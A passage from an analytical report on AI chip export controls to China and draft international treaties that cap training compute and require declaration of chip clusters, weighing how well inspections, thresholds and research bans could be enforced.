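The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's H100 and its older A100 met both conditions. Nvidia slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the arithmetic speed the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the H800 and the A800. When DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, the slower links had little effect on the worst bottleneck, which was the connection between servers, because that carried only 50 gigabytes a second.

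In October 2023, BIS replaced the test of link speed with one of "performance density", according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area, and the new test stops companies from getting round the limit with several small, fast chips. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. A data-centre chip was still exempt if its TPP was below 2,400 and its density was below 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was under both limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

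| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOP per second (16-bit) | 990 | 990 | 148 | 990 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. BIS's new test also allowed Nvidia to restore the links between chips to full speed.

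### Why the H20 is better at inference than at training

Chips running a model spend much of their time fetching weights, which the H20 does faster than the H100. Take a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, which fits on a single chip of either kind. With one user, each token takes:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the weights | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Doing the arithmetic | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.95 milliseconds |

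The chip reads data from memory and calculates at the same time, so the slower step limits its speed. The H20 generates about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48, even though the H100 costs more and calculates far faster.

Each time a chip fetches the model's weights during training, it can use them to process thousands of tokens. The chip's arithmetic speed therefore limits the speed of training, and the H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the H100. DeepSeek's 57-day training run would have taken more than a year on the same number of H20s.

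The H20 loses some of its advantage when a service is busy, because many users can share one fetch. With about 18 users, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its fetching, whereas the H100 reaches that point at nearly 150. An H100 would therefore produce more text in total for a popular chatbot. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, because the chip must also keep each user's conversation in memory and reread it. A developer could also use H20s to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

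Like the Apple computer that ran Mistral Large 4, the H20 has far more memory than its rating in H100-equivalents suggests. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would leave a cluster of 107 H20s undeclared. That cluster would have 10 terabytes of memory, enough for eight copies of Mistral Large 4 at 8-bit precision, and could read weights from memory eight times as fast as 16 H100s. A treaty meant to limit inference would have to count memory as well as computing power.

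In December 2024, BIS began to control exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. But the controls applied only to memory sold separately, so a Chinese company could still buy 96 gigabytes of it inside each H20.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 licences

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. This was the first time the controls had directly restricted a chip for being good at inference. The restriction lasted until July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. The Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, saying they were worried about its security.

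On 8 December 2025, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold. Since an H200 calculates as fast as an H100, the rule removed the restraint on training that the H20's design had preserved.

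The Federal Register (2026) sets out the conditions of the licences. Nvidia may ship at most half as many H200s to China as to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the country, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. None of these conditions limits what the buyer trains.

China has bought few H200s so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said China was trying to develop its own chips instead and was probably many years behind. Bessent serves in the government that sets the controls, so his opinion of China's progress isn't independent evidence. If he is right about the orders, some of China's chip shortage in 2026 came from its own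 decision not to buy, which makes the effect of the controls harder to measure.

### Computing power rented abroad

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy H100 chips could rent access to them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies built data centres there and supplied computing power to Chinese customers.

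The Commerce Department moved against this on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the new restrictions should make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Its main provisions work like this:

- **Rented computing power.** Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
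- **Linked sites.** The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that share work over a network. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a job between buildings.
- **Later changes.** An operator that already has the chips needs permission before it starts renting out that much power to restricted customers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.
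- **Chip sales to five more countries.** Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts, but not inference with language models. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of a restricted company. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by hiring a firm in Singapore to train its models.

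This rule is closer to a treaty provision than the earlier ones, because it limits how people use chips after the sale. Enforcement still depends on paperwork. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's failure to answer counts as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve. BIS has no inspectors at the data centres to check the answers. The rule's threshold also does not count memory, and neither does the MIRI draft's.

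BIS may also lack the legal power to do this. It claims that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited such rentals. But as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Either way, Chinese companies rented chips for three years while BIS did little to stop them, so evidence from before November 2026 only shows how well the controls worked with this large gap in them.

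### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers take to China. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Prosecuted cases give a much lower minimum. In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which is probably a few thousand chips.

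Even the low estimate is large enough to matter for a treaty. If the smuggled chips were all H100s in one place, 10,000 could train DeepSeek-V3 in 12 days, and 140,000 could complete all of Grok 4's training in about ten weeks. In practice, smuggled chips go to many buyers, few of whom could assemble a cluster of that size.

Enforcement can also be slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Bessent was publicly complaining that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid upsetting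 relations with China.

A control run by one country needs other countries' help. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Singapore, signed a declaration promising to work together against the smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA (2026). The State Department announced the declaration the day before Singapore joined the list of places to which exports need a licence.

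### Have the controls worked?

Chinese developers say the shortage of chips hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the best closed models because it had received less training.

The shortage also affects inference. Soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, the company stopped selling new credit to business customers because it was short of servers. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a great deal of compute into research on its next models. Companies may exaggerate shortages to excuse their results, but DeepSeek had nothing obvious to gain by turning away paying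 customers.

The gap between the two countries' models is nevertheless small. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

Critics can fairly say that this is a poor result for four years of controls. They can add that the controls pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently and gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a captive market. If those chipmakers succeed, the United States will lose the leverage that the controls depend on.

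Supporters reply that the controls take time to work. Chinese companies kept the chips they already had, and for long periods they could legally buy the H800 and then the H20. A country with an old stock of chips can keep up for a while but falls further behind as the largest training runs grow and rivals replace their hardware.

A serious shortage of compute would also produce a small gap if training methods improve quickly. A Chinese developer left with a tenth of its American rival's compute could match the American model 2.1 years later if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, ten months later if it falls 16-fold, and seven months later if it falls 60-fold. Distillation could shorten the wait further. The observed gap is therefore compatible with controls that cut China's compute a great deal and with controls that barely matter because Chinese companies smuggle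 or rent what they need. The statements from DeepSeek and Alibaba make a large cut more likely, at least for their largest projects.

Either way, the delay lasts months or a few years. That may help a country that wants to stay ahead, but Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, and a limit on chip transfers can't do that alone.

### Transfers under a treaty

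Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers chip production and transfers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory so that nobody could smuggle them out of the monitoring system. It would also put export controls on chips and on the equipment and materials used to make them.

The transfer clause is modeled on Article III, paragraph 2, of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each member promises not to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards, so a buyer can have the goods if it accepts inspection. American export controls depend mainly on who the buyer is, and after BIS licenses an H200 for sale to China, no inspector checks on it there.

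The nuclear treaty also gives its members something in return, because Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar exchange, in which member countries could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This would make smuggling less attractive, because members could buy chips openly for ordinary work. Bringing China into the treaty would also put its chip factories under monitoring. While it remains outside, China has every reason to build factories that nobody else can watch, and export controls add to that incentive.

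A government could also consent to the treaty in bad faith, buy chips legally and later divert them, so the clause is only as effective as the inspections in the buying country. Export controls at least keep some of the chips out of that country.

### What a limit on sales slows

The November 2026 rule gives a convenient way to compare the stages of a model's life. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s abroad, just within the limit, and uses them as efficiently as the developers in earlier examples did:

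| Job | What 750 H100s can do |
|---|---|
| All of Grok 4's training | 37 years |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 | more than 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3's full training | 5 months |
| DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero and R1 | 8 days |
| Distilling R1 into a model with 32 billion weights | 2 to 3 hours |
| Running Mistral Large 4 | 8,400 to 24,000 copies at once |

A limit on chip sales slows frontier pretraining and the largest reinforcement learning runs. It also limits how many customers a company can serve, as Alibaba and DeepSeek found. It does very little to restrict fine-tuning, distillation or running a modest number of copies of a model. The threshold is 47 times as high as the MIRI draft's declaration line, so those activities could continue even with full compliance.

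Limits on chip sales also cannot recall a model that has already been released. Even a ban on all further sales would leave DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and their copies, in circulation. BIS banned the sale to China of the chips used to train V3, but too late to stop the training or the release. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, added a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced that control, and BIS deleted it in the November 2026 rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. It would not have covered open-weight models such as V3 and R1 in any case.

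## Compute thresholds and cluster declarations in draft treaties

Export controls limit who can buy chips. A treaty can also limit what the owners do with them, if governments agree to let others check. The most detailed draft of this kind, which Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025, has two main rules. The first caps the number of operations in a training run. Nobody outside a data centre can see that number, so the second requires each member to declare every cluster large enough to exceed the cap in a reasonable time.

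### Three limits on training

Article IV sets the limits in total FLOP:

- Members must ban any training run above 10²⁴.
- They must ban post-training above 10²³.
- A developer needs approval for any run above 10²².

Anyone may train below 10²² without telling the authorities. Above that line, approval works like this:

1. The member state sends the treaty's technical body the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives its staff supervised access to the data.
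2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
3. Both sides approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model, and can order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version treated 30 days without a response from the treaty's agency as approval. The newer text instead gives the United States and China a veto over every medium-sized training run in member states.

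Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and leaves some margin for better training methods. Much of that margin may already be gone, because if the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year since December 2024, a model as good as V3 now takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft would allow with approval.

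Under the draft, inspectors would also count operations either at the precision the developer used or as the equivalent number at 16 bits, whichever is higher. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would therefore not lower a developer's count.

### The cap on changing old models

The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of models that people already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, and they accept that the use of these models can't be stopped, but they think a treaty can still prevent large changes to the models.

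The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. Otherwise, a developer could download V3, resume its pretraining and call the work a new run, with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. For V3, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train on about 450 billion more tokens, or 3% of the number DeepSeek used in pretraining.

The cap allows at least much of the work that turned V3 into R1, but less than a hundredth of Cursor's training of Composer 2.5. It therefore rules out the kind of post-training that the largest companies now do, but not necessarily the first big step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model.

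The draft limits the compute used in a "post-training run" but doesn't explain whether several runs on the same weights count as one. If they count separately, ten developers could each add 9 × 10²² FLOP to the same model in turn without exceeding the limit. Each run above 10²² FLOP would still need approval, so honest developers would have to explain what they were doing, but a developer who intended to cheat wouldn't apply.

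The draft has no separate rule for distillation. Training the student model counts, and if the student started from an older model, the 10²³ cap applies. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, so the compute used by the teacher model to generate examples seems not to count. None of the six models distilled from R1 would need approval.

There is no numerical limit on inference either. In August 2025, the authors judged that it wasn't obvious that running existing models could speed up work on superintelligence much. They also write that if someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe through use alone, a treaty will need controls on inference, which would be more invasive. The exemption for inference therefore depends on a judgement about models that are now more than a year old.

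### What members must declare

Article V covers the hardware. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed that meets at least one of three conditions:

- The chips are in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- The chips are networked to do a job together.

Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, make a covered cluster, but two do not, because exactly 16 chips is not enough. Scher and colleagues avoid drawing a sharp line between AI chips and other chips. They count any hardware that can train or run AI models and is fast enough in total. Relabelling chips would therefore not evade the rule, but the rule could also cover some buildings full of fast computers that nobody uses for AI.

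The threshold of 25 gigabits a second is meant to exempt ordinary people, since internet connections outside data centres are slower. By itself, it would do little to prevent training over slow links. A connection at 24 gigabits a second could carry all of V3's weights, at 8 bits each, in under four minutes. The participants in Covenant-72B computed for 20 minutes between exchanges and used far slower connections.

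The third condition closes this gap in law by treating 39 secret rooms of 16 H100s each that train one model together as a single covered cluster, however slow their links. Article V also forbids members from splitting up a cluster to get below the threshold. But although an inspector can measure a cable's speed, they can't tell from an undeclared room's cable that the room is training a model with 38 others.

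Once a cluster is covered, its owner's government has several duties:

- Within 120 days of the treaty's start, it must find all such clusters, put them in declared sites and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, its chips and their serial numbers where available, and how they are linked.
- It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- It must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch the move.
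- It must treat broken chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Otherwise "broken" would be the obvious label for a missing chip.

Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### Warships, missiles and nerve gas

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for declaring dangerous equipment. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers listed their capital ships and their tonnage, promised to report replacements, and scrapped dozens of vessels. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have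 declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

The training caps have a precedent in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The exemption for small clusters resembles one in the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

These comparisons work well for a large data centre, which, like a battleship, is hard to hide. They are weaker for clusters near the declaration line, which cost about $500,000 and fit in a room. The naval treaty also named old ships that had to be taken out of service. A treaty can't do that with V3, so the MIRI draft lets existing models stay in use and limits only modifications to them. Its authors write that precedents show such rules are politically possible, which doesn't mean they would work for AI.

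### What sixteen chips can do without telling anyone

The line of 16 H100-equivalents is supposed to fit the training limits. To check this, Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach 50% of their rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

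At that speed, an undeclared cluster takes 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The authors conclude that people could pass the lowest threshold on undeclared chips, but that passing the highest would be somewhat impractical. They give no time for the post-training cap, but by the same arithmetic the cluster would reach it in 73 days.

| Limit | On the authors' assumptions | At DeepSeek's actual speed per chip |
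|---|---|---|
| 10²² (approval) | 7.3 days | 3 weeks |
| 10²³ (ban on post-training) | 73 days | 7 months |
| 10²⁴ (ban on all training) | 2 years | nearly 6 years |

The cluster threshold therefore protects the ban on pretraining fairly well but the ban on post-training badly. To make a post-training run also take two years to reach its cap of 10²³ FLOP, the treaty would have to exempt only clusters below 1.6 H100-equivalents. Every server with two H100s would then have to be registered. The paper considers lowering the threshold to eight H100-equivalents, the limit that a book by its authors' colleagues described as clearly safe. That would double the times in the table, but a secret post-training run could still reach the cap in less than five months.

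Reinforcement learning is slower. If chips reach only 5–20% of their 16-bit speed, as Epoch AI assumes, 16 H100s would need one to four years to reach 10²³ FLOP. The shortage of chips would then limit a cheat more than the cap does. The 73 days apply to more efficient training, such as continuing to pretrain a downloaded model on a large body of biology papers. In that time, a model with 32 billion weights could be trained on about 520 billion tokens, and 16 H100s have enough memory to update all its weights.

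### Speed without memory

The draft measures clusters by speed because speed determines how long a forbidden training run takes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory also matters, but less. This is reasonable for training but leaves a loophole for inference, because 107 H20 chips stay within the limit and have eight times the memory of 16 H100s.

A treaty could add a memory threshold, so that a cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. This rule would lower the number of H20s that make a covered cluster from 108 to 14. It would also cover three Apple computers of the kind that ran Mistral Large 4, making it a nuisance for small companies and serious hobbyists.

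It also wouldn't stop anyone from running a single copy of Large 4, which fits within 1.28 terabytes. A memory line low enough to exclude the compressed versions too would have to cover single desktop computers. The second line could reduce the number of copies that fit in each undeclared room, so someone who wanted a million copies would need more rooms and run a greater risk that somebody talks.

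Article VII would let the technical body restrict how fast chips at declared sites read from memory, but the restriction would not cover chips in rooms that are not on the register.

### Which clusters inspectors could find

A duty to declare is worth little if governments can hide what they don't declare. Scher and colleagues are frank about this. They think finding a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy and finding one with 10,000 probably is too. At 1,000 they are unsure, and below 100 they expect it to become quite difficult. The training times below use their assumptions:

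| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Can inspectors find it? | When the authors expect to have it registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | easily | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | probably | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 | 12 days | 4 months | may be quite difficult | day 100 |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | likely to be a challenge | year 2 |

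The last column doesn't fit the treaty text. Article V gives members 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, but under the paper's timetable they would still be tracking down clusters of 16 to 100 H100s for the next two years. In those two years, a cluster of 100 H100s could complete six forbidden runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. It could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in 13 months on the paper's assumptions, or in three years at the speed DeepSeek achieved.

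Inspectors would need different tools to find clusters of different sizes. Satellites and power meters are useful from about 10,000 H100s up. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a secret cluster of 100 would add only about as much demand as 100 homes. To find these smaller clusters, inspectors would depend on sales records, site visits, informants and monitoring of the black market.

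Sales records are already incomplete. By one estimate, smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even an honest register of sales would not show where those chips are now. The low figure alone would fill 6,250 rooms with 16 chips each. The Chinese government might well find most of them if it wanted to. The harder problem for American negotiators is that it could find them and not disclose them, and Chinese negotiators would have the same worry about chips in the United States.

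The draft would also require members only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales larger than one H100-equivalent, not to register every chip outside a cluster. The authors expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered, which seems optimistic given their smuggling estimate.

### The research ban behind the thresholds

Better training methods would make all these thresholds less effective. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell to a third each year, the declaration threshold would have to drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years to keep the same abilities out of reach of undeclared clusters. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

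Article VIII is their answer. It restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or to evade the FLOP limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A division of the technical body would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which members could not fund, teach or publish. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

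The second item, the research ban, is the most directly connected to the declaration rule. If nobody improved on today's methods for scattered training, small clusters would remain an awkward way to build a large model. But the ban would come late, because researchers published DiLoCo in 2023 and the groups that trained INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have described their methods. A violator could use those methods without doing any new research. Low-rank fine-tuning and distillation are older still. Published methods are as hard to withdraw as published weights, so for everything after pretraining the ban mostly protects against future improvements.

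The draft treaty is unclear about whether its ban covers methods for using a finished model. According to the draft's commentary, the ban would have to cover advances in inference algorithms, but the article mentions only training methods, and the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting. Another article has the technical body watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable. The body could then lower the training limits, but this wouldn't affect the old models.

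Enforcing the ban would require monitoring people. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly interview a large share of a group that size and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The ban is therefore easiest to enforce on research that requires rare skill and a large cluster, which chip controls already hamper. It is harder to enforce on someone fine-tuning a model on two servers, because far more people are able to do that.

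The legal precedents cited include the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996 are also cited, but they are a less encouraging example because strong encryption spread anyway.

### A ban on use as well as training

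Miotti (2023), then at the company Conjecture, drafted a short treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. It sets its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, but applies it to more than training. Members would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the limit. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would face regulation, such as security requirements and outside audits.

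As written, this covers the whole life of a model. Under the usual count, it would be illegal to keep V3 on a hard drive. A government could enforce that against a cloud company that sells access to V3, and Miotti's draft would have members prepare emergency plans for withdrawing such access. It could do very little about private copies. The chip provisions don't help much with those, because members would report only "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, and no number defines "large".

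The draft's definition of a FLOP is also a problem. Miotti defines it as a 32-bit operation, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Under a literal reading, most of a modern training run would not count toward the limit. If inspectors instead converted by the number of bits, each of V3's 8-bit operations would count as a quarter of a FLOP, and the total would be roughly 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a little more because DeepSeek did some work at higher precision. V3 would then probably be legal. The counting rule in the MIRI draft avoids this problem.

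### Audits above a threshold

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals made since 2023 and add their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, their information security and how they run the company. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. According to a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three work, the treaty would need both the United States and China and should ideally cover military models.

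This design requires less of governments than a flat ban, since development can continue as long as the audits go well. Unlike the chip rules, its security audits also address the theft of model weights before they are widely copied, but they come too late for a model that is already public.

The tests are the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's results, and that Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't think tests can certify a system as safe. Even clear results can be hard to interpret, because a model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Some proposals in the review would make the developer show that a model is safe, while others leave it to governments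 to show that it is dangerous.

An audit also describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. If the developer publishes the weights, someone else can fine-tune them the next week on a cluster too small to reach any threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree on whether a threshold should count only pretraining or also later training and inference.

### A speed limit on inference

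Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes furthest in trying to cover the use of finished models. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), since revised, gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference. The plan starts in the United States, where the government would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the training limit and would register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

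The inference limit applies to a single AI system, which may consist of several connected models. It equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100s, so it would affect only a giant system in a giant data centre. An undeclared room of 16 H100s runs at less than a six-thousandth of the limit. Aguirre argues that capping both training and inference speed can probably prevent runaway superintelligence, though it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. That is a fair description, since the inference limit could stop one system from using the computing power of a whole data centre but would not affect criminals with a few servers.

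His rules for adding up training compute are the strictest of these designs. Under the essay's appendix, a fine-tuned model's total includes the base model's training, the fine-tuning and the compute used to prepare the data. A distilled model's total includes its teacher's training. By this count, each small model distilled from R1 would total well over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about 2 × 10²¹ for its last stage of training alone. The one generous exception is that discarded versions don't count when developers train several and a person picks the best.

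Counting a model's original training compute toward the limit on later training closes the gap that lets developers pass weights along and restart the count. But many developers can't get the figures they would need, since American companies rarely publish how much compute they used. A low limit would also rule out even small training jobs. If the MIRI draft counted this way, DeepSeek-V3's original training would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so any fine-tuning of it would be illegal, even a $16 job on two chips. A separate cap on further training of existing models is cruder, but a government has some chance of enforcing it.

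| | MIRI draft | Miotti's draft | Aguirre's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Post-training | banned above 10²³ FLOP | no separate limit | added to the base model's total |
| Distillation | only the student's training counts | no separate rule | the teacher's training counts too |
| Inference | no numerical limit | banned for models above 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second for each system |

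### Low limits and high limits

The proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would start controls at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Among them, Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to exceed 10²³ and no one to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. National rules have generally been looser, with thresholds of 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the American executive order, since revoked.

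A low limit is safer if everyone obeys it and harder to police if someone doesn't. The number of chips it takes to reach each limit within a year, again on the MIRI authors' assumptions, makes the trade-off plain:

| Limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 |

Inspectors could probably find a cluster big enough to break Aguirre's limit within a year, because it would be larger than the 10,000 H100s that the MIRI paper describes as fairly easy to spot. They might well miss the 32 chips needed to break the MIRI limit. But Aguirre's example limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice what xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4, so it would have permitted every model of that generation. Which limit is better depends mainly on how dangerous models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP are, which nobody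 can calculate in advance.

Drafters expect the limit to change, wherever it starts. Miotti proposes that members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. In a year, the compute needed for a given ability may fall by a factor of three or more. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest a review every couple of months. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it.

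### Where the diplomacy stands

No government has proposed a treaty like any of these. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither includes a limit on compute or a duty to declare chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise also concerns use rather than hardware.

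Scher and colleagues sketch how two rivals might get from talks of this sort to a full treaty. In the first stage, they issue joint declarations, begin to track chips and make limited declarations about them. In the second, they set up secure channels between officials, make yearly confidential reports on the location and capacity of data centres, and give advance notice of the largest training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them only in the third stage, and the limits take effect in the fourth. An incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the September announcements did not include the chip declarations from the first.

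## Safeguards built into or attached to chips

A register of chips depends on honest declarations, and the MIRI draft predicts that clusters of 16 to 100 H100s will be hard to find if a government hides them. Safeguards built into chips or attached to them could do some of the inspectors' work by reporting or limiting where and how people use the chips. Location checks and usage licences affect who has a working chip, while the other designs are meant to affect what the chip does. Nvidia already runs a simple location check on more than 100,000 chips, but most of the other safeguards are much further from use.

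### Location checks

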